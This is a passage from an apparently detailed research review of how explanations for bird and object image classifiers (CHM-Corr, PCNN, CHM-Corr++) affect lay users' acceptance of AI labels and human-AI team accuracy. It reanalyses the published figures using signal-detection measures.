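These calculations assume that people would accept right and wrong labels at the same rates as in the study, however common wrong labels were. If people became less strict when errors were rare, the boxes would do less harm than calculated.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, found a change of this kind. They asked 78 people to decide whether two photographs showed the same face, with an AI's prediction on the screen. Either 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs showed different people, but the participants weren't told this. When different faces were rare, people became much more willing to answer "match".

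People seem slower to notice a change in how often the AI is wrong. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. Over four blocks of ten recordings, the share of correct recommendations fell from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. Only 12.5% of the participants reported the decline unprompted, and 37.5% did so when asked directly. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, they still ended up agreeing with the AI about 42% of the time.

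The bird task is more like the heart-sound study. People can often see for themselves that two faces differ, but lay users who get no feedback can hardly tell how many bird labels were wrong, so their habits could plausibly stay roughly the same, at least for a while. But participants in the heart-sound study had been told that the AI was 96% accurate, which may have made them slower to doubt it.

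### Boxes on the background

Boxes on the background may have made people doubt the Sayornis label, and such doubt could also explain why people who were shown boxes rejected more labels in general. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this but do not test it.

Background boxes could make people more cautious, more discerning or both. If the boxes appear equally often with right and wrong labels, they lower trust in every label and shift only the criterion. If the classifier matches more background when it is wrong, people who heed the boxes as a warning should get better at telling right labels from wrong ones, which would raise d′. In fact d′ barely changed, which fits general distrust better, though the margin of error doesn't rule out a modest warning effect.

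The hand-marked body parts on the CUB photographs could provide a direct test. Researchers could use them to estimate how many of the five boxes in each explanation miss the bird, and check whether more boxes miss when the label is wrong. They could then check whether users rejected labels more often when more boxes missed.

The ImageNet results fit this idea poorly. Boxes can land on the background in ImageNet images too, as in a photograph of an ibex against the sky, yet showing them raised the rejection rate by less than three percentage points. Perhaps people who could recognise the object themselves paid less attention to how the classifier had matched it.

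Hidden features, such as the California gull's leg tips, may explain why some correct labels are hard to accept. They don't explain why people rejected more correct labels when shown boxes, since people without boxes couldn't see those features either.

### Evidence from other kinds of explanation

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measured how well people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice (sensitivity, d′) and their general reluctance to follow it (criterion, c). Four of their ten datasets, with more than 50,000 decisions by 1,423 people about online reviews and skin lesions, included explanations. The 16 versions of these explanations included highlighted words, heatmaps and example cases. Compared with advice alone, the explanations produced no clear overall pattern in either d′ or c.

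The people in these datasets rejected the AI's advice too often, the opposite error from the bird users. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to correct advice 34% of the time and to incorrect advice 20% of the time. By the formulas above, that is a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6. They already had their own answer to defend, whereas a lay user looking at an unfamiliar flycatcher usually does not. An explanation that makes people more cautious about accepting advice could therefore help bird users in a balanced test but harm people who already ignore too much good advice.

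*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* examined advice on selecting job applicants. In one experiment, explaining the advice raised the odds of a correct decision by about 26% when the advice was wrong and lowered them by about 4% when it was right. More caution would produce this pattern, but neither the gain on wrong advice nor the difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

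In a further experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 75 people matched faces with an AI's help. On half of the trials, they also saw a percentage showing how similar the AI had rated the two faces. This is close to the bird task, because the extra information describes how well two images match. Seeing the score raised accuracy by 1.1 points overall, but people improved only when the AI's prediction was right.

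Kokje and colleagues report that sensitivity (d′) rose on trials where the AI's prediction was correct. Their d′ measures how well people told matching faces from different ones, not how well they told good advice from bad. On these trials, anyone who follows the AI more closely will score higher, even without looking at the faces more carefully. Participants did rely on the AI more when they saw the similarity ratings, so the higher sensitivity may reflect greater trust rather than better judgement.

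## Do examples from rival classes help more than marked patches?

Pictures of other species that a bird might belong to helped users more in one study than marked patches did in another, but the studies differ too much to rank the methods. The pictures made people reject more labels, as marked patches did in the 2022 study. The pictures may also have made people better at telling right labels from wrong ones, which marked patches do not seem to have done.

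### Why five pictures of one species persuade

In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), who include all three researchers behind the 2022 study, attribute over-reliance to the choice of exemplars. In slides on the same work, *Probable-class Nearest-neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy*, they give the example of an elegant tern that a classifier labels "Caspian tern". Both species are white seabirds with black caps, so a user who sees five images of Caspian terns finds that they all look like the query image and accepts the label.

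The query image's resemblance to the Caspian terns is weak evidence for the label, because the user sees the terns most similar to the query image whether or not the label is right.

PCNN stands for probable-class nearest neighbours. It shows the user the training image closest to the query image from each of the five species that the classifier ranks as most likely. In the example, these are a Caspian, an elegant, a least, a Forster's and an Arctic tern. The user can then judge which of the five birds the query image resembles most. If the elegant tern fits better than the Caspian tern, that counts against the label "Caspian tern".

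A user can find the right species from the display only if it is among the five shown. On CUB, ResNet-50 ranks the true species first for 85.86% of photographs and among its top five for 97.48%. So when its top label is wrong, one of the other four pictures shows the true species about 82% of the time. When the label is right, a lay user may still prefer one of the four rivals because its pose happens to match.

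### The comparator that produced the labels

The labels in the user study came from ResNet-50 combined with a second network, the comparator, which estimates the probability that two images show the same class. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues trained the comparator on pairs of similar photographs. For the pairs from different species, they used species that ResNet-50 had ranked among its ten most likely, so the comparator had to learn small differences.

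To label a photograph, the system takes the ten likeliest species and compares the query image with the nearest training image of each. It then multiplies two numbers for each species:

final score = classifier's probability × comparator's score

For the image of the elegant tern, ResNet-50 gave "Caspian tern" a probability of 64% and "elegant tern" 31%. The comparator scored them 0.33 and 0.99. Multiplying each probability by its comparator score gives about 0.21 and 0.31, so the label changes to "elegant tern", the correct one. On CUB, this reweighting raised accuracy from 85.83% to 88.59%. Training the comparator on pairs from randomly chosen species instead raised it to only 86.55%.

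They also tried ranking the ten species without ResNet-50's probabilities. The comparator's scores alone gave 87.72%, the cosine similarity of whole images 60.20%, and the Earth Mover's Distance between patches 54.83%. EMD-Corr uses the same distance and does much better, probably because it takes a vote among 20 images instead of relying on one image per species. Still, the 54.83% result suggests that a good patch match with a single photograph is poor evidence for one species over a close relative.

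### What 60 users did

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues recruited 60 lay volunteers at their own institution. One group saw the five nearest images of the predicted species, and the other saw one image from each of the five most likely species. Neither group saw marked patches. Each volunteer answered Yes or No to 30 predicted labels, out of 300 correct and 300 wrong labels drawn from CUB.

The last three rows of the table are new calculations from the published figures, using the same formulas for sensitivity and criterion as for the marked patches.

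| | Five images of the predicted species | One image from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 33 | 27 |
| Right labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| All labels accepted | 85.15% | 64.81% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |
| Accuracy with equal numbers of right and wrong labels | 56.6% | 64.5% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Criterion c | −1.05 | −0.43 |

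The published gain of ten points is somewhat too large. By chance, the predicted-class group judged 525 wrong labels and only 465 right ones, which lowers the accuracy of people who accept almost every label. The other group judged 404 wrong labels and 406 right ones. If both groups had judged equal numbers of right and wrong labels, the gain would be about eight points.

Both groups saw the same number of pictures, so the gain came from which examples people saw, and perhaps from the names attached to them. In the trial shown on the slides, each picture carries the name of its species, so one group read "Caspian tern" five times while the other read five different names. A list of alternatives could make people doubt a label before they compare any birds.

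Some details of the study are unclear. The appendix gives the group sizes as 35 and 25, but the numbers of answers match the 33 and 27 in the main text. According to the appendix, the researchers hid the confidence scores for the classes, but all six sample screens show the classifier's confidence in its label, such as "10%" for a painted bunting. If both groups saw this number, it should not favour either group, but it may have affected how often people said Yes.

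### Sharper judgement or more rejections

Users who saw rival species rejected 27 percentage points more of the wrong labels and 11 points more of the right ones than the predicted-class group did. About 71% of these extra rejections were of wrong labels, close to the 69% for CHM-Corr's boxes. But the predicted-class group accepted far more wrong labels than CHM-NN users did, and greater strictness alone would not have produced quite this result.

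Under the equal-variance model, if the predicted-class users had kept their sensitivity of 0.58 but become strict enough to reject 49% of the wrong labels, they would have accepted about 72% of the right ones. The users who saw rival species accepted 80%. The model also implies that moving only the criterion to −0.43 would have raised accuracy in a balanced test from 56.6% to about 60.4%. That is roughly half of the gain, and the rest reflects higher sensitivity.

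The rise in d′ is 0.24, which chance could explain, since the margin of error is about 0.27 even if every answer were independent of the others. The published acceptance rates differ slightly from what the other rows imply, perhaps because some figures are averages over users. Calculating d′ from the acceptance rates and overall accuracies instead gives a rise of 0.19.

The case for sharper judgement is stronger if users' impressions of wrong labels vary more than their impressions of right ones. If the curve for wrong labels were 25% wider, users shown examples from the predicted class would have accepted only about 66% of the right labels had they been stricter.

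The same study design gave a smaller gain on photographs of 120 dog breeds. According to the slides, accuracy rose from 63.55% to 69.21%, and people caught significantly more errors. The slides do not list acceptance rates, so they do not show how much of that gain came from stricter answers.

In ordinary use, the stricter answers users give when shown rival species would lead to more mistakes overall. The classifier labels 88.59% of CUB photographs correctly. At that rate, users who behaved as they did in the study would be right 83.2% of the time with examples from the predicted class and 76.3% of the time with examples from rival species. It would be better to show rivals only if accepting a wrong label were more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one.

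### Why the score cannot be ranked against CHM-Corr's

Users who saw CHM-Corr's marked patches scored 69.72% on CUB in 2022, while users in another test who saw examples from rival species scored 64.58%. This does not show that marked patches work better, because almost everything else about the two tests differed.

The classifiers made different mistakes. CHM-Corr mislabels about 970 of the CUB test photographs and the comparator system only about 660. The errors that remain after the comparator's correction may well involve more similar species, and people find such errors harder to catch. Each study also selected its own photographs, and the two computed the displayed confidence figures differently.

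In the 2022 study, users saw six photographs of the predicted species before every judgement. The description of the later study includes no such step, so its users may have had only the five exemplars to judge from.

The participants also differed, because the later study used volunteers and did not apply the 2022 study's qualifying round or 55% cut-off. Its predicted-class group averaged 54.55%, so the cut-off would have excluded about half of that group.

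We can roughly gauge how much these differences matter from the 2022 kNN group, whose users scored 64.75%, ten points above the later group with nearly the same display. That is twice the gap between CHM-Corr and the rival-species group.

Comparing the gain within each study makes more sense. Showing examples from rival species added about eight points in a balanced test, and CHM-Corr's boxes added four. The margins of error overlap, and the rival examples had more room to help because their comparison group did badly. The evidence leans slightly towards rival examples.

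### Other ways to show a contrast

*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes an earlier experiment with a program that recognises sketches. Some people saw other drawings from the same class, such as more avocados, and others saw similar drawings from different classes, such as a pear or a potato. Participants then rated how capable the system was and how well they understood it. According to *Comparables XAI* (2026), the experiment showed that comparative examples reveal an AI's limitations more effectively. This agrees with the bird study, but the ratings do not measure whether people can spot the system's individual mistakes.

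Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, go further by leaving out the classifier's label. The user sees the nearest training image from every class and chooses a class. They call this neutral decision support, because the user has no label to accept. It suits tasks with two classes, such as telling butterflies from moths, but a task with 200 bird species would need a shortlist like PCNN's.

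How much such examples help depends on whether people see the similarity that the network found. Liu and colleagues trained a network on both class labels and people's judgements of which images look alike. With examples chosen by this network, lay people correctly classified 79.1% of chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or not, 15.3 percentage points more than with examples from a network trained only on labels.

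They also point out that pairing the nearest image of the predicted class with the furthest image of the rival class makes the prediction look right whether or not it is. They used this display only to test their networks, and they warn that it would probably cause over-reliance. PCNN avoids the problem by taking the closest image from each rival species.

Ford and Keane reduced over-reliance without examples from rival classes, by showing typical images of the predicted class instead of the nearest ones. The typical digits were farther from the query image and closer to the average of their class, so a wrong label was easier to see. With typical digits, people judged 70% of the labels correctly and took 12.9 seconds per digit, compared with 65% and 15.7 seconds with nearest neighbours. Unlike PCNN's examples from rival classes, the typical digits hardly made people doubt correct labels.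 But Kannada digits are clean and centred, and a typical Caspian tern would still look much like an elegant tern.

Typical images of rival classes might also make better examples than the nearest ones, which PCNN uses and which may show unusual birds. Ford and Keane cite evidence that people asked to explain a misclassified image often change it substantially, towards a typical member of a class, rather than making the smallest change that would be enough.

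Recent methods still add contrast, in different forms. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) retrieves the closest training images from the predicted class and the closest from all other classes, reusing distances it has already computed. It is meant for inputs unlike the training data, which may not include the input's true class. If that class is missing, the retrieved images can help a user only by showing that none of them matches the input. *Comparables XAI* borrows from property valuation, in which a valuer compares a house with similar houses and adjusts for the differences. Its explanations add such adjustments to the examples, so users do not have to work out the differences themselves.

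### Separating marks from rivals

None of these studies varied both marked patches and rival-class examples in the accept-or-reject task. The 2022 study varied the marks but took every example from the predicted species, while the PCNN study varied the species but used no marks. The lessons by Goyal and colleagues and in *SCOUT* marked differences between two species, but they tested whether people could name birds afterwards. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* reports that the lesson by Goyal and colleagues had only 26 participants and that its differences reached confidence levels of 87% and 51%, below the 95% researchers usually require.

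A two-by-two experiment would separate the effects. It needs four groups that judge the same photographs with the same labels, confidence scores and introductions to each species. Only the exemplars and the boxes would change:

| | Boxes hidden | Boxes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Five images of the predicted species | A | B |
| One image from each of five likely species | C | D |

If each letter stands for a group's result, the average effects are

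boxes = ((B − A) + (D − C)) / 2

rivals = ((C − A) + (D − B)) / 2

The difference (D − C) − (B − A) shows whether boxes help more when rivals are present. Boxes on the bills of five species might help more because they would lead the user to compare bills. But if boxes and rivals both work mainly by making people suspicious, boxes might add nothing when rivals are present. The researchers should therefore calculate all three quantities for sensitivity and criterion as well as for accuracy.

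CHM-Corr could supply many of the images for group D, since its 20 voting images often include other species and it has already matched their patches. When all 20 show the same species, it would also have to match patches with images of the next most likely species.

The boxes in group D would still mark similarities. On five terns, they might all land on the black cap, which does not distinguish the species. An extra group could see boxes on the features that differ between the predicted species and its closest rival, as in the bird lessons. Another could see rivals chosen at random, to check whether any list of alternatives makes people doubt the label. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) used a similar control. It compared explanations that contrast the AI's choice and a sensible alternative with explanations that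 use a random alternative.

If users' scores have a standard deviation of about nine points, as in the earlier studies, 40 people per group would usually be enough to detect an average effect of four points. Detecting a four-point difference in how much the boxes help with and without rivals would take about 160 per group, or 640 in all.

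## Do a person and a classifier together beat either alone?

Nguyen and colleagues reported that a person and a classifier together can be more accurate than either alone (complementary team accuracy), but their figures only partly support this. On everyday objects, the teams beat the classifiers by one to two and a half percentage points, but probably did no better than people would by judging every label alone. On birds, most teams beat the people but hardly beat the classifiers. The most accurate team on each dataset used no explanation.

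### Dividing the images by confidence

The team divides the work according to the classifier's confidence score. If the score is at least a threshold T, the classifier's label stands. If it is lower, a person sees the label and any explanation and answers Yes or No. If X is the share of images with a score of at least T, then

team accuracy = X × (classifier's accuracy on those images) + (1 − X) × (people's accuracy on the rest)

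For ResNet-50 on ImageNet with T at 45%, the classifier handles 88.50% of the images and is right on 89.15% of them. People judge the other 11.50% with an accuracy of 84.62%. The team's accuracy is therefore

0.8850 × 89.15 + 0.1150 × 84.62 = 78.90 + 9.73 = 88.63%

Nguyen and colleagues calculated the team's accuracy from answers they had already collected in the accept-or-reject task, using only the answers to labels that scored below T. They did not test a person and a classifier working together. The users in the accept-or-reject task had seen labels with all kinds of scores, but people in a live team would see only labels with low scores. That might make them more suspicious, or they might get used to the low scores.

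The classifier's accuracy "alone" also has an unusual meaning here. ResNet-50 labels 83.14% of these ImageNet photographs correctly, but the paper gives its accuracy alone as 86.11%. The higher figure is consistent with counting the correct decisions of a rule that accepts every label with confidence of at least T and rejects the rest. With T at 45%, the rule accepts a right label for 78.90% of images and rejects a wrong one for 7.26%, so it decides correctly for 86.16%. The same rule reproduces the paper's other figures for classifiers alone to within about 0.3 percentage points.

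This makes the comparison with the team fair, since both get credit for rejecting a wrong label. But rejecting a label doesn't give the image a correct one. If the score counted only correctly labeled images, no team could beat its own classifier, because people can reject labels but can't supply new ones.

### The gain without explanations

The table gives the published accuracies in percent. Nguyen and colleagues chose T for each classifier using a small set of images left out of the final test.

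| | ResNet-50 (no explanation) | kNN | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, classifier alone | 86.11 | 85.95 | 85.91 | 85.36 |
| ImageNet, team | 88.63 | 87.24 | 88.02 | 87.89 |
| ImageNet, gain | +2.52 | +1.29 | +2.11 | +2.53 |
| CUB, classifier alone | 87.38 | 87.40 | 86.88 | 85.48 |
| CUB, team | 87.45 | 86.66 | 86.86 | 86.25 |
| CUB, gain | +0.07 | −0.74 | −0.02 | +0.77 |

On ImageNet, the team with no explanation gained as much as the CHM-Corr team and reached a higher accuracy. It also had the highest accuracy on CUB. The gains therefore come mostly from dividing the work, because people can raise accuracy when they judge only the labels that the classifier is unsure of, whether or not they see an explanation.

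How much they add depends on how they compare with an automatic No on the same images:

gain = (1 − X) × (people's accuracy below T − accuracy of always rejecting below T)

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, always rejecting the classifier's label would be correct for 63% of the images below T, while people were correct on 85% of the labels they judged there. On CUB, with T at 55%, always rejecting would be correct for 61%, and people were correct on 59%. Lay users can often tell that an uncertain label for a household object is wrong, but they struggle to do this for a sparrow.

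CHM-Corr's 0.77-point gain is the only one on CUB that might be real. Applying the automatic rule at the team's own threshold raises the classifier's accuracy from 85.48% to about 85.7%, which reduces the gain to about half a point. The margin of error from the number of answers alone is about ±0.6 points.

It is harder to show that the teams beat people alone. Nguyen and colleagues compare the teams with users' scores in the balanced test, such as 81.56% for ImageNet users with no explanation, but the team scores use the classifier's ordinary error rate. If the same users judged every ImageNet label at that error rate and answered as they did in the study, they would score about 88.4%, almost the same as the team's 88.63%. The kNN, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr teams would score roughly a point or less below their own users. On ImageNet, the team's advantage is that people have far fewer images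 to judge.

On CUB, by contrast, every team except kNN's would beat its own users by more than four points. Those users always saw the classifier's label, so they were not working alone. The study did not test how well people could name the birds or objects without it.

### Marked patches on uncertain birds

Marked patches make people reject more labels, so they should help most below the threshold, where many labels are wrong. With T at 45%, only about 41% of the CUB labels that CHM-Corr and EMD-Corr give below the threshold are right, well under the break-even shares for the boxes.

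The teams with and without boxes use the same classifier and the same threshold, so any difference between them comes from the people.

| CUB, T at 45% | CHM-Corr | EMD-Corr |
|---|---|---|
| Images left to people | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| People's accuracy, boxes hidden | 53.19% | 47.67% |
| People's accuracy, boxes shown | 63.58% | 58.70% |
| Team accuracy, boxes hidden | 84.91% | 85.69% |
| Team accuracy, boxes shown | 86.25% | 86.86% |
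| Always rejecting below T | 85.7% | 86.9% |

Showing the boxes raised people's accuracy on these labels by more than ten points with both classifiers. Because people judged so few of the images, this added only 1.3 points to the CHM-Corr team's accuracy and 1.2 to the EMD-Corr team's. Without boxes, both teams did worse than a rule that rejects every uncertain label. With boxes, the EMD-Corr team matched the rule and the CHM-Corr team did slightly better.

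On ImageNet, the boxes made little difference to the teams' scores. At the thresholds used for the published results, the EMD-Corr team scored 88.02% with boxes and 87.80% without, while the CHM-Corr team scored 87.89% with boxes and 88.05% without.

### Too many errors below the threshold

The team estimate has a sampling problem. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, users gave 455 answers about labels that scored below 45%. Only 47 of these answers, or about 10%, concerned right labels. In the full set of images, about 37% of the labels below the threshold are right:

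(83.14 − 78.90) / 11.50 = 0.37

The gap arises because the test had equal numbers of right and wrong labels, although ResNet-50 is right about five times as often as it is wrong. Each wrong label was thus about five times as likely to enter the test as each right one. Applying this factor to the real mix below the threshold gives an expected 10.6% of right labels, close to the 10.3% in the test. The same happened on CUB, where 31 of the 329 answers for ResNet-50 with T at 55% were about right labels, or 9%, compared with 39% in the full set.

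The formula for team accuracy weights the uncertain images by their real share of the total, but it takes people's accuracy on them from this distorted mix. In their appendix, Nguyen and colleagues attribute the team's success to the classifier's very low accuracy below the threshold, citing the 47 right and 408 wrong labels. Someone who said No to all 455 would have been correct 90% of the time, more often than the actual users.

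Correcting for the distortion probably would not erase the ImageNet gain. The paper does not report how often users accepted right labels below the threshold, but the total number of correct answers limits what that rate could be. If users accepted 90% of these labels, correcting the mix would raise the gain for ResNet-50 from 2.5 to about 2.7 points. If they accepted only half, the gain would fall to about 1.3 points. It would disappear only if they accepted about one in eight or fewer.

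Correcting the mix of right and wrong labels matters more for the boxes. In the test, roughly nine in ten of the uncertain CUB labels were wrong, so almost any extra rejection raised people's accuracy. In reality, about six in ten are wrong, so needless rejections lower accuracy more. Across all confidence scores, the boxes made people reject 7 percentage points more of CHM-Corr's right labels and 8 points more of EMD-Corr's. If the same were true below the threshold, the boxes would add about 0.6 points to the CHM-Corr team's accuracy and 0.5 to the EMD-Corr team's, less than half the published differences.

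The loss on right labels could be larger below the threshold T, where people have more reason for doubt. The boxes would stop helping if they made people reject about 22 percentage points more of the right labels there. Researchers could settle this by using the individual answers to calculate accuracy separately for right and wrong labels below T, then combining the two in their real proportions.

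### Similar teams in 2025 and 2026

In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) avoided the sampling problem by having people judge every item in a realistic set. They collected 1,918 sentences from answers by the language model Gemini and asked people and an AI fact-checker whether each was accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of several people.

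Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the people's vote otherwise. This left 280 sentences to the people, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The combined accuracy was 89.3%, a statistically significant gain of 1.6 points over the AI alone. Choosing the threshold on the same sentences somewhat inflates the result, but they found gains across a range of thresholds. The people also had the advantage of voting, whereas the 2022 estimate uses individual users' answers.

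Jain and colleagues then tested what help to give people on the uncertain sentences. Search results with quoted evidence significantly improved people's accuracy and brought the team's to 91.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. This suggests trying matched photographs without the classifier's label. The benefit may not last, though, because after participants had more practice, the evidence no longer significantly improved their accuracy, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it.

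The gain from combining people with an AI can nearly disappear when the AI is much better than the people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) combined lay people's answers with those of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, on questions about knowledge, long texts and deception. The AI alone scored 68.9%, the people alone 49.9% and the best team 69.3%. The study was far too small to establish a gain of 0.4 points.

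Xu and colleagues found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence did not reliably pick these out. On the questions about deception, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so a confidence threshold cannot work there, however good the people are. Confidence was a better guide to correctness for the bird classifiers of 2022. About 90% of EMD-Corr's labels were right above the 45% threshold, and about 41% were right below it.

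Real teams also have to decide when to rely on the AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 24 live quiz matches with 23 human experts and 16 AI agents. The players chose when to hand a question to an AI and whether to adopt its suggestions. The teams did better than either the people or the AI agents alone, even though players sometimes ignored correct suggestions and accepted misleading ones. These players were experts, unlike the lay users who judged the birds.

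### What reviews of human-AI teams have found

Across many experiments, people usually do better with an AI's help, but the combination usually does worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by roughly 0.53 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' g). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination scored roughly 0.35 standard deviations below whichever was better alone.

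Their earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), covered mostly older kinds of AI and found the same pattern, with a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against the better of person or AI alone. According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), combinations gained 0.46 when people were better at the task than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses were in decision tasks, while combinations did better at creating content.

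A confidence threshold is meant to get around this by picking out the images on which people are better, even if the classifier is better overall. It picked out such images on ImageNet but hardly any on CUB. The 2026 review somewhat supports dividing work in general, since combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task came closer to beating both people alone and AI alone.

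That association does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues also used AI agents to find the papers and extract the results, and checked only small samples by hand. Their review excludes simple classifiers, so it provides no direct evidence about systems like CHM-Corr.

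## Does letting people choose the patches help?

Only one study has let people choose which patches the classifier compared. Those people judged its labels about as accurately as people who saw fixed explanations. But the study was small and could have missed a gain as large as the one found in 2022 from marking patches.

*Allowing Humans to Interactively Guide Machines Where to Look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) introduces CHM-Corr++, an interactive version of CHM-Corr. Users can replace patches that mean little to a person, such as background or plumage that many species share, and see whether the label changes.

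### Choosing patches on a grid

The user first sees CHM-Corr's usual explanation: a label, five exemplars and the coloured boxes. The query image also has a 7 by 7 grid, and the user can select any of its cells. The classifier then compares only the selected patches with the 50 shortlisted training images, reranks those images and shows a new label, exemplars and boxes. The user can repeat this as often as they like, but their task is always to judge whether the original label was right.

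In one example, the query image shows a cardinal. CHM-Corr used only patches from the bird's body and labelled it a summer tanager. Males of both species are largely red, so a patch of red feathers does little to distinguish them. When the user selected patches that covered both the body and the beak, the label changed to "cardinal". This gave the user a reason to answer No, the correct response to the original label.

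CHM-Corr++ shows pictures of a rival species only after the user finds a selection of patches that changes the label, whereas PCNN shows them for every photograph.

### Eighteen people and 1,400 decisions

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 18 people, mostly master's and doctoral students in machine learning. Their expertise was in AI rather than birds, though the paper calls them expert users. As in the 2022 study, the researchers sampled 300 correct and 300 incorrect labels. Each participant completed one or more sets of 20 decisions. When participants could adjust the explanations, they selected new patches and saw a new prediction an average of 1.93 times per photograph.

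| | Fixed explanations | Adjustable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of 20 decisions | 28 | 42 |
| Right labels judged | 283 | 443 |
| Wrong labels judged | 277 | 397 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Right labels accepted | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 60.13% | 59.39% |

Making the explanations adjustable hardly changed the results. The formulas used earlier for marked patches give a sensitivity (d′) of 1.30 with fixed explanations and 1.35 with adjustable ones, and a criterion of −0.39 and −0.44, respectively. People accepted about 40% of the wrong labels with either type.

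### What so small a study could detect

Nguyen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.749 for the difference in overall accuracy, which gives no sign of a real effect but does not rule one out. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about −4.6 to +6.4 percentage points. That range includes the four-point gain from CHM-Corr's boxes in 2022.

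A study of this size would reliably detect a gain in overall accuracy only if it were at least about eight points. For wrong labels alone, the gain would have to be about 11 or 12 points, because each set of 20 contained only about ten of them.

Even these figures are optimistic. The published p-value matches a test that treats the 70 sets as coming from 70 different people, but only 18 took part. Sets from the same person tend to be similar, so they provide less information than sets from different people. The paper also doesn't report how many people used both displays, or in what order. Those who did might have done better on the second display because they had practised on the first.

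Much of the uncertainty comes from the short sets. The score of someone who is right 73% of the time will vary by about ten points from one set of 20 to another through luck alone, which accounts for most of the spread that Nguyen and colleagues observed. Researchers would need about 125 people in each group to detect a gain of four points with sets this short.

### Labels that change and labels that survive

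The overall average conceals large differences according to what happened after the user chose new patches.

| Original label | After the user's selection | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.80% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong species | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong species | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right species | 65.43% |

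People trusted a label more when it stayed the same after they selected patches, which helped them when the label was right and hurt them when it was wrong. In one case, CHM-Corr had mislabelled a lazuli bunting as an indigo bunting, and a new selection changed the label to the right species. In another, it had correctly identified a rufous hummingbird, but the user's selection changed the label to "Anna hummingbird", which gave the user a reason to reject the correct label.

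If a label stays the same when someone chooses other patches, that can reasonably count as evidence that the label is right. A label that rests on one accidental match should change with other patches, whereas a correct label should find support in several parts of the bird. The study's figures support this. Its percentages for right labels correspond to 326 that stayed the same and 117 that changed, so about 74% survived. For wrong labels, the published averages allow only a range, but roughly 28% to 47% survived, which is clearly lower.

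Still, this evidence is too weak to settle the question on its own. Someone who accepted every label that stayed the same and rejected every label that changed would score between 63% and 73% in a balanced test. The participants scored about 73%, so following this rule alone would not have improved on their judgement.

The original label can survive a new selection of patches and still be wrong. If the true species is missing from the shortlist, the label may survive because it has no good competitor. It may also survive when two species share nearly every visible feature, because the new patches then show the same resemblance in a different place.

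The user's choice of patches matters too. Selecting a second patch of red feathers hardly tests the label "summer tanager", but selecting the beak does. A lay user may not know which is the better test. This is a basic difficulty with the approach, since anyone who knows which parts distinguish two species already has much of the knowledge the explanation is supposed to supply.

People may also stop too soon. The grid in CHM-Corr++ allows more than 500 trillion selections, but the average user tried about two. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) let 24 people edit bird photographs through six menus, each with two options, and watch the explanation and the predicted species change. Half found this overwhelming, and nine had trouble with the number of possible images, which was only 64. The researchers did not measure whether editing made people's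 decisions more accurate, but they warn that users might continue until the explanation fits what they already believe.

The gap between 52.55% and 65.43% also has a margin of error of at least ten points, and the changed label may not have caused it. Wrong labels that are easy to overturn may be easier to recognise as wrong, so people might have rejected more of them even without touching the grid.

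### Why the grid may not have helped

One explanation Nguyen and colleagues offer for their result is that the birds in CUB are usually centred and clearly visible, so CHM-Corr already uses patches from the bird. They suggest testing the tool on cluttered scenes, where a classifier has more trouble finding the object.

In 2022, CHM-Corr was more accurate with the patches it chose itself than with body parts that people had marked by hand, which suggests that human guidance has little room to improve the classifier on these photographs. Guidance can easily make the classifier worse, as the participants' selections turned about a quarter of the right labels into wrong ones. At CHM-Corr's ordinary error rate on CUB, replacing the original labels with the edited ones would have lowered accuracy from 83% to about 70%, even if the selections had also corrected half of the wrong labels. This shows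 that a changed label is often worse than the original, but it isn't a fair measure of what careful guidance could do, because the participants were testing labels rather than trying to correct them.

The birds being centred in the images is a less convincing explanation for why the users themselves did not improve. A patch can lie on the bird and still be useless for telling two species apart, as in the cardinal example. There, the user had to choose which part of the bird to compare, and a cluttered background would not make that choice easier.

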